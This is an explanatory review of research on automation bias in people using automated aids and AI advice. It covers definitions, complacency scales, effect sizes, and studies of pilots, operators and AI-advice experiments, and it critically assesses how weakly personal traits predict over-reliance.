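# Why personal traits explain little of the variation in automation bias

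## What is automation bias, and what does it mean for a trait to explain it?

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated aid to follow its advice when the advice is wrong, or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Psychologists began to study it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Later studies covered hospitals, control rooms and people who take advice from AI systems. Part of the difficulty is that the aids are usually good, so someone who follows an aid that is right 94 times in 100 does well nearly all the time.

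People respond differently to automated aids, so it is natural to ask what kind of person is more prone to automation bias. Parasuraman and Riley, who described how people use and misuse automation, listed large individual differences among the reasons its use is hard to predict. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of early experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, raised the possibility that some people are innately more vigilant than others and left it to further research. Researchers have since tested various traits and usually found small or inconsistent links with behaviour. How much we can conclude from these findings depends on how automation bias and traits are defined, and on how small the links are.

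### Two kinds of error

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, divides automation bias into two types of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive or warning from the aid, either without checking other available information or despite it.

The first experiment in the report produced both. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. They also watched a set of gauges and pressed another button if a needle went into the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that displayed a message about each event and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always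 right.

On six of the 100 events the aid displayed nothing. A needle would sit in the red for ten seconds, no message would appear, and a student who had got used to waiting for the message would not press the button. That is an omission error. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events on average; students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The unaided group matters, because without it a missed gauge could be ordinary inattention. (The report's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, which does not fit its own average of 2.44 misses. The 41% error rate in Aviation Today's account does fit.)

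The clearest example of a commission error comes from trained pilots. Aviation Today describes an experiment in which pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that an engine fire would also show on five other indicators. When the alerting system displayed a false fire message, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

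Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, define the term slightly differently, as errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so this definition includes the cause of the errors. Researchers can count the errors in an experiment, but they have to infer the shortcut.

### Complacency, trust and reliance

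Complacency concerns how often a person checks an automated system. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) find broad agreement on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some proper standard requires, and performs worse as a result. They are uneasy about inferring complacency only from an error, since that partly defines complacency by its supposed result. The alternative is to call a person complacent when they check less often than the system's real reliability warrants.

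On that definition, either complacency or automation bias can occur without the other. A controller who never looks at the raw data is complacent even on a day when the aid makes no mistakes. A pilot who reads every gauge, sees that they contradict the warning and acts on the warning anyway has made a commission error without any lapse in checking. Complacency also depends on the setting. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

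In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues instead link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, which makes Skitka's omission error a sign of complacency. Skitka's usage is more useful for studying traits because it separates what people did from how closely they were watching, and a trait might be related to only one of these.

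*More Than a Feeling*, a paper on trust in robots, draws on earlier literature to define trust as, roughly, the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, the observable act of accepting or using an aid's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Skitka's students showed a milder mismatch between trust and reliance. They guessed on average that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong directives.

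Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is then the share of incorrect recommendations that a person accepts. In Skitka's experiment, the aid gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, a rate of 65%.

The over-reliance rate can be high even when overall accuracy is good. If the aid is right 94 times in 100 and a person accepts every recommendation, the person scores 94% overall but has an over-reliance rate of 100%. Skitka's aided students also made more correct responses over the whole session than the unaided ones (88.67 against 83.68 out of 100). The rate can also overcount errors caused by the aid, because someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. One remedy is to record the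 person's own answer before showing the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step protocol of this general kind.

### Traits, states and attitudes

A trait is a characteristic that stays fairly stable over time and across situations. A state is a passing condition, such as fatigue or low motivation. An attitude is a view of a particular thing, and it can change with experience of that thing. Three people might miss the same red gauge for different reasons. One has never been in the habit of checking things, whether bank statements or sat-nav directions. Another is at the end of a night shift. The third has used the automated aid for a month and has not yet seen it fail. Only the first person missed the gauge because of a trait, but it is impossible to tell this from the error alone.

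The most common map of this ground is Hoff and Bashir's (2015), which divides trust in automation into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes it as a stable trait that exists before any contact with the system. Goroza and Miller (2025) list the four sources of variation that Hoff and Bashir identified: culture, age, gender and personality.
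- Situational trust depends on the occasion. Some of it comes from outside the person, from the environment and the features of the system, and some from inside, where *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* counts mood, engagement and fatigue. States belong here.
- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. As *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains, it has an initial part, which people form before they use the system, and a dynamic part, which they form while using it.

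Only one of the model's three layers is a trait. And because the model concerns trust, even a strong disposition can lead to an error only by affecting how much a person trusts the particular aid, and then whether they decide to rely on it.

The traits that researchers test most often are these:

- The Big Five: broad dimensions of personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).
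- Propensity to trust: general readiness to trust automation, with questionnaire items such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to."
- Complacency potential: a general tendency to monitor automation too little; one item on the oldest scale asks whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a teller.
- Need for cognition: how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking.
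- Cognitive abilities: chiefly working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and use it at the same time.

Some of these do not fit the word "trait" well. Merritt and colleagues describe the items on the oldest complacency scale as attitudes toward various forms of automation, and an attitude toward cash machines may not last once the machines are gone.

### What it means to explain variation

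Researchers usually report the link between a trait and behaviour as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one doesn't help in a straight-line prediction of the other. Variance is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. The variance explained, *r*², is the share of the variance in behaviour that a straight-line prediction from the trait accounts for.

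The squares shrink quickly, but they are not easy to picture. So take 100 people and split them at the median on some trait, 50 high and 50 low. Split them again at the median on over-reliance. With no link at all, 25 of the high scorers would land in the more over-reliant half. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the counts come out like this:

| *r* | Variance explained | High scorers in the more over-reliant half | Low scorers in the more over-reliant half |
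|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | 27 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| .20 | 4% | 28 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| .30 | 9% | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

At *r* = .20, then, a manager who used the trait to pick out the over-reliant half would be right 56 times in 100, against 50 for a coin. (Some textbooks illustrate the same correlation with 30 against 20. That is correct when both quantities are plain either-or categories, and too generous when they are continuous scores that somebody has cut in half.)

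The same relationship can be expressed as a number of mistakes using Skitka's data on commission errors. Her students' scores had a mean of 3.92 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, estimated from the distribution she reports. If a trait correlated at .20 with those scores, people one standard deviation above average on the trait would average about a third of an error more than the mean. Knowing the trait would reduce the typical miss in predicting an individual's score from 1.70 errors to 1.67. This is close to useless for choosing pilots one at a time, but a gap of 56% against 44% might still be worth knowing about over thousands of operators and millions of decisions.

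A small correlation can also result from a chain of larger ones. If a trait correlated at .50 with trust in a particular aid, that trust correlated at .40 with over-reliance, and the trait affected over-reliance only through trust, the trait and over-reliance would correlate at .50 × .40 = .20. The trait would then explain only 4% of the variation in over-reliance, even though it worked as the theory predicts.

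A variable can explain variation in the statistical sense without causing it. Skitka asked her aided students whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the tasks, and their answers correlated at .66 with their commission errors, explaining 44% of the variance. But she asked after the session, so students who had just followed the aid all six times may have been describing what they had done. The question was also about this particular aid, so the answers reflect an attitude toward it and are not evidence of a trait.

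The outcome needs as much scrutiny as the predictor. Merritt and colleagues gave a new complacency questionnaire to 475 online workers, and its monitoring items correlated at −.42 with complacency, or about 18% of the variance. That would be a large effect in this field, but the complacency was hypothetical. People read scenarios and indicated how often they would check the system. Such answers may not match behavior, since the pilots who shut down their engines had also given sensible answers on paper.

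### Three questions that are easy to merge

People clearly differ in how often they follow wrong directives within a single session. Of the 39 aided students whose commission errors Skitka analysed, one followed none of the six wrong directives and nine followed all six. Some spread would appear by luck even among identical people. But if every student had had the same 65% chance of following each directive, about three would have followed all six and four or five would have followed two or fewer. The actual numbers were nine and ten, so luck alone does not explain the spread.

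A single session cannot show whether the students differ consistently, because tiredness or a misunderstanding of the instructions could have affected a student's responses to all six directives. The relevant measure is between-person variance, the part of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. To estimate it, researchers have to observe the same people again on another day or with another aid.

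A correlation with a questionnaire directly addresses only one of the three questions, whether measured traits capture the difference. The correlation depends on the reliability of the measures, meaning how consistently each one ranks people when repeated. A correlation near zero would fit equally well if nobody were lastingly more prone to automation bias than anybody else, or if people had large, lasting differences but the questionnaires measured the wrong things.

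## What have studies of pilots, operators and monitoring tasks found about traits?

Researchers first looked for complacency-prone people in aviation, where people had blamed accidents on complacency for years before anyone tried to measure it. *Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993) describes a case from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incident reports. Air traffic control told a crew to cross a certain point at 24,000 feet. The captain then entered a new cruise altitude and speed in the flight computer, which deleted the crossing restriction. Neither pilot had open the screen page that lists such restrictions. The aircraft slowed its descent, and the crew noticed too late and crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain blamed the crew's confidence that the computer would make any crossing they had programmed.

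Singh and colleagues wanted to measure how much people differ in this kind of confidence, which they called complacency potential and distinguished from complacent behaviour. They thought an attitude such as overconfidence may lead to poor monitoring only when it coincides with other conditions, such as unfamiliar equipment, heavy workload, fatigue or bad communication in the crew. A pilot might skip items on a take-off checklist for years without harm, until one of the skipped items fails on a busy day. So when they devised the first scale, they already expected its link with behaviour to vary with conditions.

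### The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale

Singh and colleagues wrote 100 statements about the benefits and drawbacks of automation, and four readers who knew the incident reports picked 20 of the statements. Four of the 20 were fillers to catch careless answers. The other 16 covered, for example, whether automatic landing systems have made air travel safer, and whether the respondent would program a video recorder to tape a television programme or start the tape by hand. Each of these 16 was scored from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 16 to 80. The 139 undergraduates who took the scale averaged 57.7, above the midpoint of 48.

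The scale did well on the usual tests of reliability. Its internal consistency, or how closely its items agree with one another, was .90 out of 1. Forty-four of the students filled it in again three months later, and their two sets of scores correlated at .87. Whatever the scale measures seems to be stable for at least three months, as a trait should be.

The participants in this study did not operate any automation. The evidence that the scale measured something distinct was its correlation of .05 with a questionnaire about using microcomputers for planning and decisions. This suggests that complacency potential is not just a liking for computers, but it doesn't show what complacency potential is. Scores also had weak, mostly non-significant associations with age, education and computer experience.

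The scale was less reliable in a later study. Merritt and colleagues gave their 475 online workers the 12 items that the researchers could find in print. Singh and colleagues had sorted these items into four groups (confidence, reliance, trust and safety), with internal consistencies between .82 and .95. Merritt and colleagues got .71 for confidence and between .34 and .39 for the other three. The total score was more consistent, at .74, but neither a four-part structure nor a single dimension fitted the answers. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the original sample may have been too small for a stable result, and that some items refer to technology few people still use.

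### Complacency scores and missed failures

Most experiments on complacent behaviour in this tradition use a desktop simulation much like Skitka's. Participants do the joystick task and pump fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, while an automated system monitors four engine gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occur every ten minutes. The automation corrects most of them, and the participant has ten seconds to notice each of the others and press a key. In Skitka's terms, a malfunction that both the automation and the participant miss is an omission error. These researchers count it as complacency, although it does not show how often the participant checked the gauges.

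Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used this set-up with 40 people to test the effect of the automation itself. For some participants the automation caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and for others it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. People missed more failures when the rate was constant, and whether that rate was high or low made no significant difference. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures in every condition. Any effect of a person's traits would have to be detected alongside these large effects of the situation.

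*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) used both the scale and the simulation with 24 people who were not pilots. Among those with high complacency scores, people with higher scores tended to detect fewer failures (r = −.42). That correlation explains 18% of the variance, but the sample is tiny. If the high scorers were half the group, 12 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.80 to +.20, which includes no link and a weak link in the opposite direction. Introversion-extraversion had no relationship with monitoring. People who felt more energetic detected more failures at first when the automation's reliability was constant, but feeling energetic is a state rather than a trait. The paper calls the relationships modest.

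Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, summarises another test with 40 people. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes them as undergraduates whom the experimenters split at the median. They filled in the complacency scale and questionnaires on boredom proneness (how easily a person gets bored) and cognitive failure (everyday absent-mindedness). Some then worked with automation whose reliability stayed constant, and others with automation whose reliability varied.

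High scorers on the complacency scale who worked with constant reliability monitored worse than the other three combinations of score and reliability, which did about equally well. The test statistic for this interaction (*F* = 11.49) implies that it explains roughly 23% of the variance left over by the other factors. That is a large effect for this field, and it fits the idea that complacency potential affects behaviour only under certain conditions.

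Other results from the same experiment make the finding harder to interpret. High scorers also made nearly twice as much error on the joystick task, which they did by hand (30.15 against 15.98), and they rated the workload as heavier. People who are struggling with a joystick have less attention left for gauges, whatever they think of automation. High scorers were also far more prone to boredom. The gap between the groups (25.87 against 14.85) is equivalent to a correlation of about .80, which is surprisingly high for two questionnaires on such different subjects, cash machines and boredom. Because the two traits overlapped so much in a sample of 40 people, it is impossible to tell which one was related to the missed failures. Prinzel thought that boredom was part of the explanation.

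DeVries's (2001) master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, concludes more firmly that personality predispositions influence who becomes complacent. The thesis covers the same three traits and appears to describe the same experiment, so it does not add a second finding.

In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), Prinzel tested self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can manage a task. Thirty people with 0 to 110 hours of flying experience rated their confidence at a plain monitoring task, on which the more and less confident halves performed equally well. A week later they used the flight simulation. Prinzel scored their monitoring on a measure that combines correct detections with false alarms, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confident half scored .89 and the less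 confident half .74. The less confident people whose automation had constant reliability monitored worst.

Confidence also had a drawback. When the workload rose, participants could hand the joystick task to the automation, and 87% of the less confident people did so, but none of the confident people did. The confident group then reported a much heavier workload and, by Prinzel's account, performed worse. So the people who relied more on automation were worse off in one part of the experiment and better off in another.

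The main effect is implausibly large. The test statistic (*F* = 247.82, with 28 degrees of freedom) implies that splitting people into two groups by a questionnaire accounted for about 90% of the variance between them, though the two groups had just done equally well on another monitoring task. A larger study may find an effect in the same direction, but almost certainly a smaller one. Confidence in one's ability at a particular task is also closer to an attitude than to a trait.

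None of these experiments used airline pilots, although the accidents that prompted them happened to professional crews.

### The revised scale

Merritt and colleagues wanted a new scale because the old items were dated and because the concept of complacency had changed. By 2019 researchers had come to think of it as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual ones. The old items mostly ask whether people trust various devices, and a person who trusts a device may still monitor it.

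They wrote ten new items that name no particular technology. Most describe a busy person, because the researchers suspected that almost everyone would otherwise claim to monitor carefully. The answers fell into two groups, one about using automation to ease workload ("Automation should be used to ease people's workload") and one about monitoring ("Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time"). Scores on the two groups correlated at only .14, so being happy to hand over work seems to have little to do with whether someone thinks the automation needs watching.

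The outcome was the hypothetical checking, which respondents rated for five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, while imagining that they were very busy. These are the correlations with it:

| Questionnaire | Correlation with self-rated checking | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| New monitoring items | −.38 | 14% |
| High expectations of automation | −.25 | 6% |
| Propensity to trust machines | −.15 | 2% |
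| Complacency-Potential Rating Scale | −.08 | under 1% |
| New workload items | −.07 | under 1% |
| Preference for multitasking | .00 | 0% |

The abstract gives the first correlation as −.42, but that is a regression coefficient. The paper's table of correlations gives −.38, so the variance explained is nearer 14% than 18%. Merritt and colleagues also describe the direction of the link in two opposite ways. The wording of the items favours the reading that people who think monitoring is a waste of time say they would do less of it.

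It is unsurprising that the new items are linked to how often people say they would watch automation, because someone who agrees that watching it "takes time away from more important or interesting things" has nearly answered that question already. The old scale, whose items are less closely related to the outcome, explained almost nothing. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the new items against real behaviour, for example by tracking eye movements, and note that their respondents mostly knew automation from things like in-car navigation.

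### The Air Force meta-analysis

The US Air Force has a practical interest in this question because it uses aptitude tests to assign people to jobs, and more of those jobs now involve supervising automated systems. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis for the Air Force Research Laboratory, because the existing experiments were small and their results conflicted.

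Brady and colleagues included a study of performance with automation only if participants had automated help during the task, which ruled out experiments such as those in which people flew a drone by remote control. Many researchers had measured personality in passing and never published the correlations, so Brady and colleagues calculated them from other statistics or asked the researchers for them. They then averaged the correlations, giving more weight to larger samples.

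Cognitive abilities correlated most strongly with performance. The correlation was .52 for spatial ability, the capacity to picture objects and rotate them mentally, and .43 for working memory. It was .33 for attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention at will, though this was self-reported. Among 100 people, a correlation of .52 would put 34 of the 50 with the best spatial ability in the better-performing half, compared with 25 by chance.

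The Big Five had weaker links. Conscientiousness correlated at .26, which would put 29 of the 50 most conscientious people in the better half. Its 95% confidence interval runs from .08 to .42, so it could explain anything from under 1% to about 18% of the variance. Neuroticism correlated at −.17 and agreeableness at .15, and openness had a small, non-significant correlation. The estimate for extraversion was near zero, but its interval runs from −.44 to .36, so extraversion could matter a good deal in either direction, or in opposite directions in different tasks. Brady and colleagues had too few studies to check.

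Brady and colleagues also pooled studies of plain monitoring tasks, such as watching a display for rare signals, and of multitasking, because operators of automated systems do a lot of both:

| Trait or ability | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (solving novel problems) | no studies | .40 | .42 |
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Attentional control (self-reported) | .33 | .28 | .16 |
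| Conscientiousness | .26 | .19 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | −.15 | −.16 |

The abilities and neuroticism keep the same sign across all three columns, but conscientiousness does not. Its multitasking figure is tiny, but every study that Brady and colleagues found reported a negative correlation. They suggest that conscientious people get stuck on details when they should be moving on to the next task. They also cite an experiment by Lin (2017) in which conscientious people relied less on automation under high workload and then were less accurate and missed more tasks.

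Some characteristics outside the Big Five correlated with performance about as strongly as attentional control did. People who play more video games performed better with automation (a correlation of .30), though frequent players may differ from other people in many ways. On monitoring tasks, people who cope with stress by tackling the problem did better (.34) and people who cope by avoiding it did worse (−.33). Brady and colleagues also report a positive correlation (.31) between boredom proneness and performance with automation, which would mean that easily bored people did better. But their explanation, that boredom makes it hard to stay vigilant, makes sense only if easily bored people did worse, so the sign is probably an error or the result of reversed scoring.

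There are two reasons not to read these figures as correlations with automation bias. The first is that the outcome measured is task performance. The operator described earlier, who accepts every recommendation from an aid that is right 94 times in 100, performs better than a second operator who ignores the aid and is right 90 times in 100. But if each decision has two options and the second operator's mistakes are independent of the aid's, the second operator agrees with only about one in ten of the aid's wrong recommendations, while the first agrees with all of them. A trait that made people more like the first operator would therefore correlate positively with both performance and automation bias. Lin's conscientious participants, who relied less and scored lower, show that this can happen in practice.

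The other reason is that Brady and colleagues found too few studies with an outcome in common to estimate any correlation between traits and complacency. Their literature review cites several experiments in which people with better attentional control were less complacent. *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* concerns a similar problem, a delay in responding when one automation failure follows another. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported that this delay correlated with working memory and the ability to sustain attention, but it did not say how strongly. These are hints that cognitive ability also protects people against missing failures, but they are much weaker than the evidence on performance.

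Brady and colleagues warn that the true links with personality may be stronger than the ones they pooled. Many of the studies used very short questionnaires, some with only ten items for all five traits, and did not report how reliable the questionnaires were.

### Traits and trust

Traits might also affect automation bias through trust. Brady and colleagues found that self-reported trust correlated moderately with agreeableness and conscientiousness, and had a lower correlation with neuroticism. People who expected automation to perform almost perfectly also tended to report higher trust, but believing that a machine either works perfectly or is useless had almost no relationship with trust. The estimates for these two beliefs come from studies by the same authors, which Brady and colleagues flag as a possible source of bias.

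*Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) describes two other meta-analyses that compared how the person and the system affect trust. Hancock and colleagues (2011) pooled studies of trust in robots, grouped the influences into robot, human and situational factors, and found that the robot's performance mattered most. Schaefer and colleagues (2016) studied automated systems more broadly and found that human characteristics also play a role in trust.

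The first of these is limited evidence that the person hardly matters, because Hancock and colleagues had far fewer studies of human and situational factors than of robot factors, and called for more. Experimenters can also vary how often a robot fails, but they cannot assign personality traits to participants. And both meta-analyses are about trust, which does not always match whether people use a system.

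Research on single characteristics is just as unsettled. Gallimore and colleagues showed 200 online workers a video of a security robot that used a dazzling light on a man at a checkpoint. Women reported more trust in the robot than men did. Earlier studies of gender and trust in automation were inconsistent, and in several experiments with money, men trusted more.

Neither of the two standard reviews of automation bias describes a type of person who is prone to it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that complacency and automation bias result from personal, situational and automation-related characteristics acting together, and that both occur in experts as well as novices. In a 2012 systematic review of 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare, Goddard and colleagues listed cognitive style, experience with the task and with decision aids, trust, and confidence as user factors. Of these,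 only cognitive style, a person's habitual way of thinking through a problem, is clearly a trait.

### Which traits are weak, and for what

In Brady and colleagues' averages, working memory explains about 18% of the variance in performance with automation and spatial ability about 27%, more than any personality trait does. Conscientiousness and neuroticism have small links with performance, and there is too little evidence on extraversion to say whether its link is weak or strong. The claim that personal traits explain little is therefore wrong about performance unless it excludes cognitive abilities.

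The evidence on missed automation failures comes from a handful of laboratory experiments with 24 to 40 people each. People who scored high on the complacency scale missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Extraversion made no difference in the one experiment that tested it. The largest effects are the least believable. The old complacency scale and propensity to trust only weakly predict how often people say they would check a system. The new monitoring items predict this better, partly because they are almost the same question.

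These experiments cannot show whether any trait makes people more likely to follow bad advice, which is the other half of automation bias, because the automation in the simulation never gave a wrong recommendation. It either corrected a fault or overlooked it.

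## What have studies of people taking advice from AI found about traits?

Newer experiments with AI systems mix wrong recommendations with right ones, so researchers can count how often each person accepts a wrong one. A participant reads a question, sees the AI's answer (or can ask to see it), and then gives a final answer. The samples are also larger, often hundreds of people.

Researchers measure different outcomes. Some measure the over-reliance rate. Others count how often people ask for the AI's advice, ask people how much they relied on it, or check whether people side with the AI on questions with no right answer. Only the over-reliance rate measures automation bias directly.

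Several of the papers report odds ratios instead of correlations. An odds ratio of 1.09 per point means that each extra point on a questionnaire multiplies the odds of the outcome by 1.09, so a small odds ratio on a long scale can represent a larger overall effect than a large one on a short scale. Converting an odds ratio into a rough share of variance explained requires allowing for how widely people's scores vary and assuming that a continuous tendency lies behind each yes-or-no choice.

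### Leaving decisions to others

*Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who dislike making decisions are more likely to leave them to a chatbot. In the study, 810 volunteers aged 12 to 90 sorted ten statements about food into facts and myths, such as the myth that pregnant women should eat for two. They could answer at once or click to see ChatGPT's verdict, and then click again for an explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong, and the instructions warned that the AI might make mistakes.

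A questionnaire measured three ways of coping with decisions. Vigilance means gathering information thoroughly, and hypervigilance means deciding in an anxious rush. Buckpassing, measured by items such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me," means leaving the decision to someone else.

People who scored high on buckpassing asked to see the verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for people who scored low, a difference of less than one look over ten statements. The three coping styles together explained 0.6% of the variance in looking, nearly all of it due to buckpassing. After Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, nutrition knowledge and beliefs about AI, the link with buckpassing was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (*p* = .06), and its share fell to about 0.3%.

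People looked at 30% of the verdicts on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If everyone had had the same 30% chance of looking each time, the standard deviation would have been about 14 points. So people differed within the session, but the questionnaire captured almost none of the difference.

Buckpassing was more closely linked to how much people said afterwards that they had relied on the AI. Of the high scorers, 20% said they had relied on it most or all of the time, compared with 12% of the low scorers. The odds ratio was 1.09 per point on a scale from 0 to 12, or about 2% of the variance. People also spent about half a second less on the explanations for each point they scored on buckpassing, and about half a second more for each point on vigilance. The average was 14 seconds.

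It is less clear whether buckpassers over-relied. When the verdict was wrong, people who looked at it answered correctly 23% of the time, compared with 57% for people who didn't look. Since "fact" and "myth" were the only options, those who looked agreed with 77% of the wrong verdicts, though they may have looked mainly when they were unsure and likely to be wrong anyway. Buckpassers did a little worse than others after seeing a wrong verdict, but the difference was not significant. Mei and colleagues conclude that they cannot say whether buckpassers over-rely on advice as well as ask for it more often. They also describe buckpassing as a way of coping with stress that depends partly on the context, rather than as a stable trait.

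### Need for cognition

The best-known result on need for cognition comes from Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. The interfaces reduced over-reliance, and people high in need for cognition benefited more. Other researchers have often cited this as evidence that people who enjoy thinking over-rely less. But a trait that helps people benefit from these interfaces may not protect them when they use an ordinary one, so that claim needs separate evidence.

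Two studies of students are relevant, and the second nearly repeats the first. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 50 undergraduates each worked through 14 Python problems with a chatbot that gave a recommendation for every problem. Eight recommendations were sound, and six contained a planted error, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026) reports results from 432 undergraduates with the same mix of good and bad recommendations.

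Both studies measured appropriate reliance, the share of the 14 recommendations that a student handled correctly, by accepting a sound one or rejecting a flawed one. These are its correlations with the questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | 50 students | 432 students |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | .37 | .04 |
| Programming literacy (self-rated knowledge) | .37 | −.04 |
| Programming self-efficacy (confidence) | .33 | .02 |
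| Trust in the chatbot, asked afterwards | −.30 | −.42 |

In the pilot, need for cognition explained 14% of the variance, which would have made it one of the strongest traits in this field. In the larger study it explained about 0.2%. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlation barely overlap, running from .10 to .59 in the pilot and from −.05 to .13 in the larger study. The larger study's estimate is much more reliable. Part of the gap may also come from the pilot's questionnaire, which asked whether students enjoyed thinking about programming problems and so probably measured interest in programming as well as a general enjoyment of thinking.

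Even the pilot gave little evidence that need for cognition protects against automation bias. Students who scored high on it did better mainly because they rejected fewer of the sound recommendations (*r* = −.31). None of the questionnaires students filled in beforehand, including the one on need for cognition, correlated significantly with over-reliance.

In the larger study, students accepted 86% of the flawed recommendations on average, or about five of the six, and rejected only 2% of the sound ones. They accepted so many of both kinds that little variation was left for any trait to explain. But this can't fully explain the near-zero correlations, because trust in the chatbot correlated at −.42 with appropriate reliance in the same data.

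Pitts and colleagues also tested whether need for cognition changed the link between trust and reliance. Among students who trusted the chatbot little, those higher in need for cognition relied on it more appropriately, but this advantage shrank as trust rose. The interaction was significant (*p* = .04), but adding need for cognition and this interaction to trust raised the variance explained only from 17.3% to 18.3%.

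### Open-minded thinking

Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and give it a fair hearing. The experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) appears to show that this disposition makes people more vulnerable to plausible but wrong AI answers, though one might expect it to protect them.

The researchers gave 214 online workers in the UK and the US five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, and most then answered questions meant to make them think critically about the plan. One group identified the AI's assumptions, another imagined what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did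 both. A control group just clicked to continue. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it caught the error, or raised no false alarm when there was none.

Ghosh and colleagues report that people who scored higher on open-minded thinking had lower odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.86). If scores varied by no more than about one point on the six-point scale, open-minded thinking explains at most 3% of the variance.

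However, the direction of this result is probably wrong. In the raw results, the group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate, followed by the group that answered both sets of questions, the control group and the group that imagined changes. The statistical model that produced the odds ratio exactly reverses this order, with adjusted accuracy running from 33% for the assumptions group to 58% for the group that imagined changes. People were also less accurate on the tasks with errors in the raw results, but more accurate on them in the model. Adjusting for differences between participants cannot explain that, because every participant did all five tasks. Most likely, the model predicted inaccurate feedback but was labelled as predicting accurate feedback. If so, open-minded people did better, as one would expect.

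The same correction would reverse the result for need for cognition, which had an odds ratio of 1.21 and fell just short of significance (*p* = .07). So under either coding of the model, one of these two traits associated with careful thinking tended to go with worse feedback.

In a separate model of whether people changed their rating of the AI's work after the prompts, those higher in open-minded thinking were less likely to do so (an odds ratio of 0.60, at most about 7% of the variance). Here the ordering of the groups matches the raw results, so the sign is probably right. This is surprising for people who supposedly welcome contrary evidence, though someone who judged the work carefully the first time has less reason to change their mind. The outcome counted changes in either direction, so a changed rating was not necessarily a corrected mistake.

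### Agreeableness and self-rated AI literacy

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK decided whether to approve a budget for a flood-barrier system in a fictional city. They first read an assessment by human experts that recommended setting money aside for risks, and made a decision. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. The assistant's tone was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not tailor its explanations to the participant's job and hobbies.

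In each group, 54% to 60% of the people who first approved the budget then rejected it. Warmth and tailoring had no detectable effect on these decisions, though both affected how much people's confidence in the experts changed.

Two of the person-level measures predicted who sided with the assistant. Participants who rated themselves more familiar with seven AI-related terms, a form of self-reported AI literacy, were more likely to side with it (a standardised coefficient of .18, or about 3% of the variance). More agreeable participants were less likely to do so (−.14, about 2%). The other four Big Five traits did not significantly predict this.

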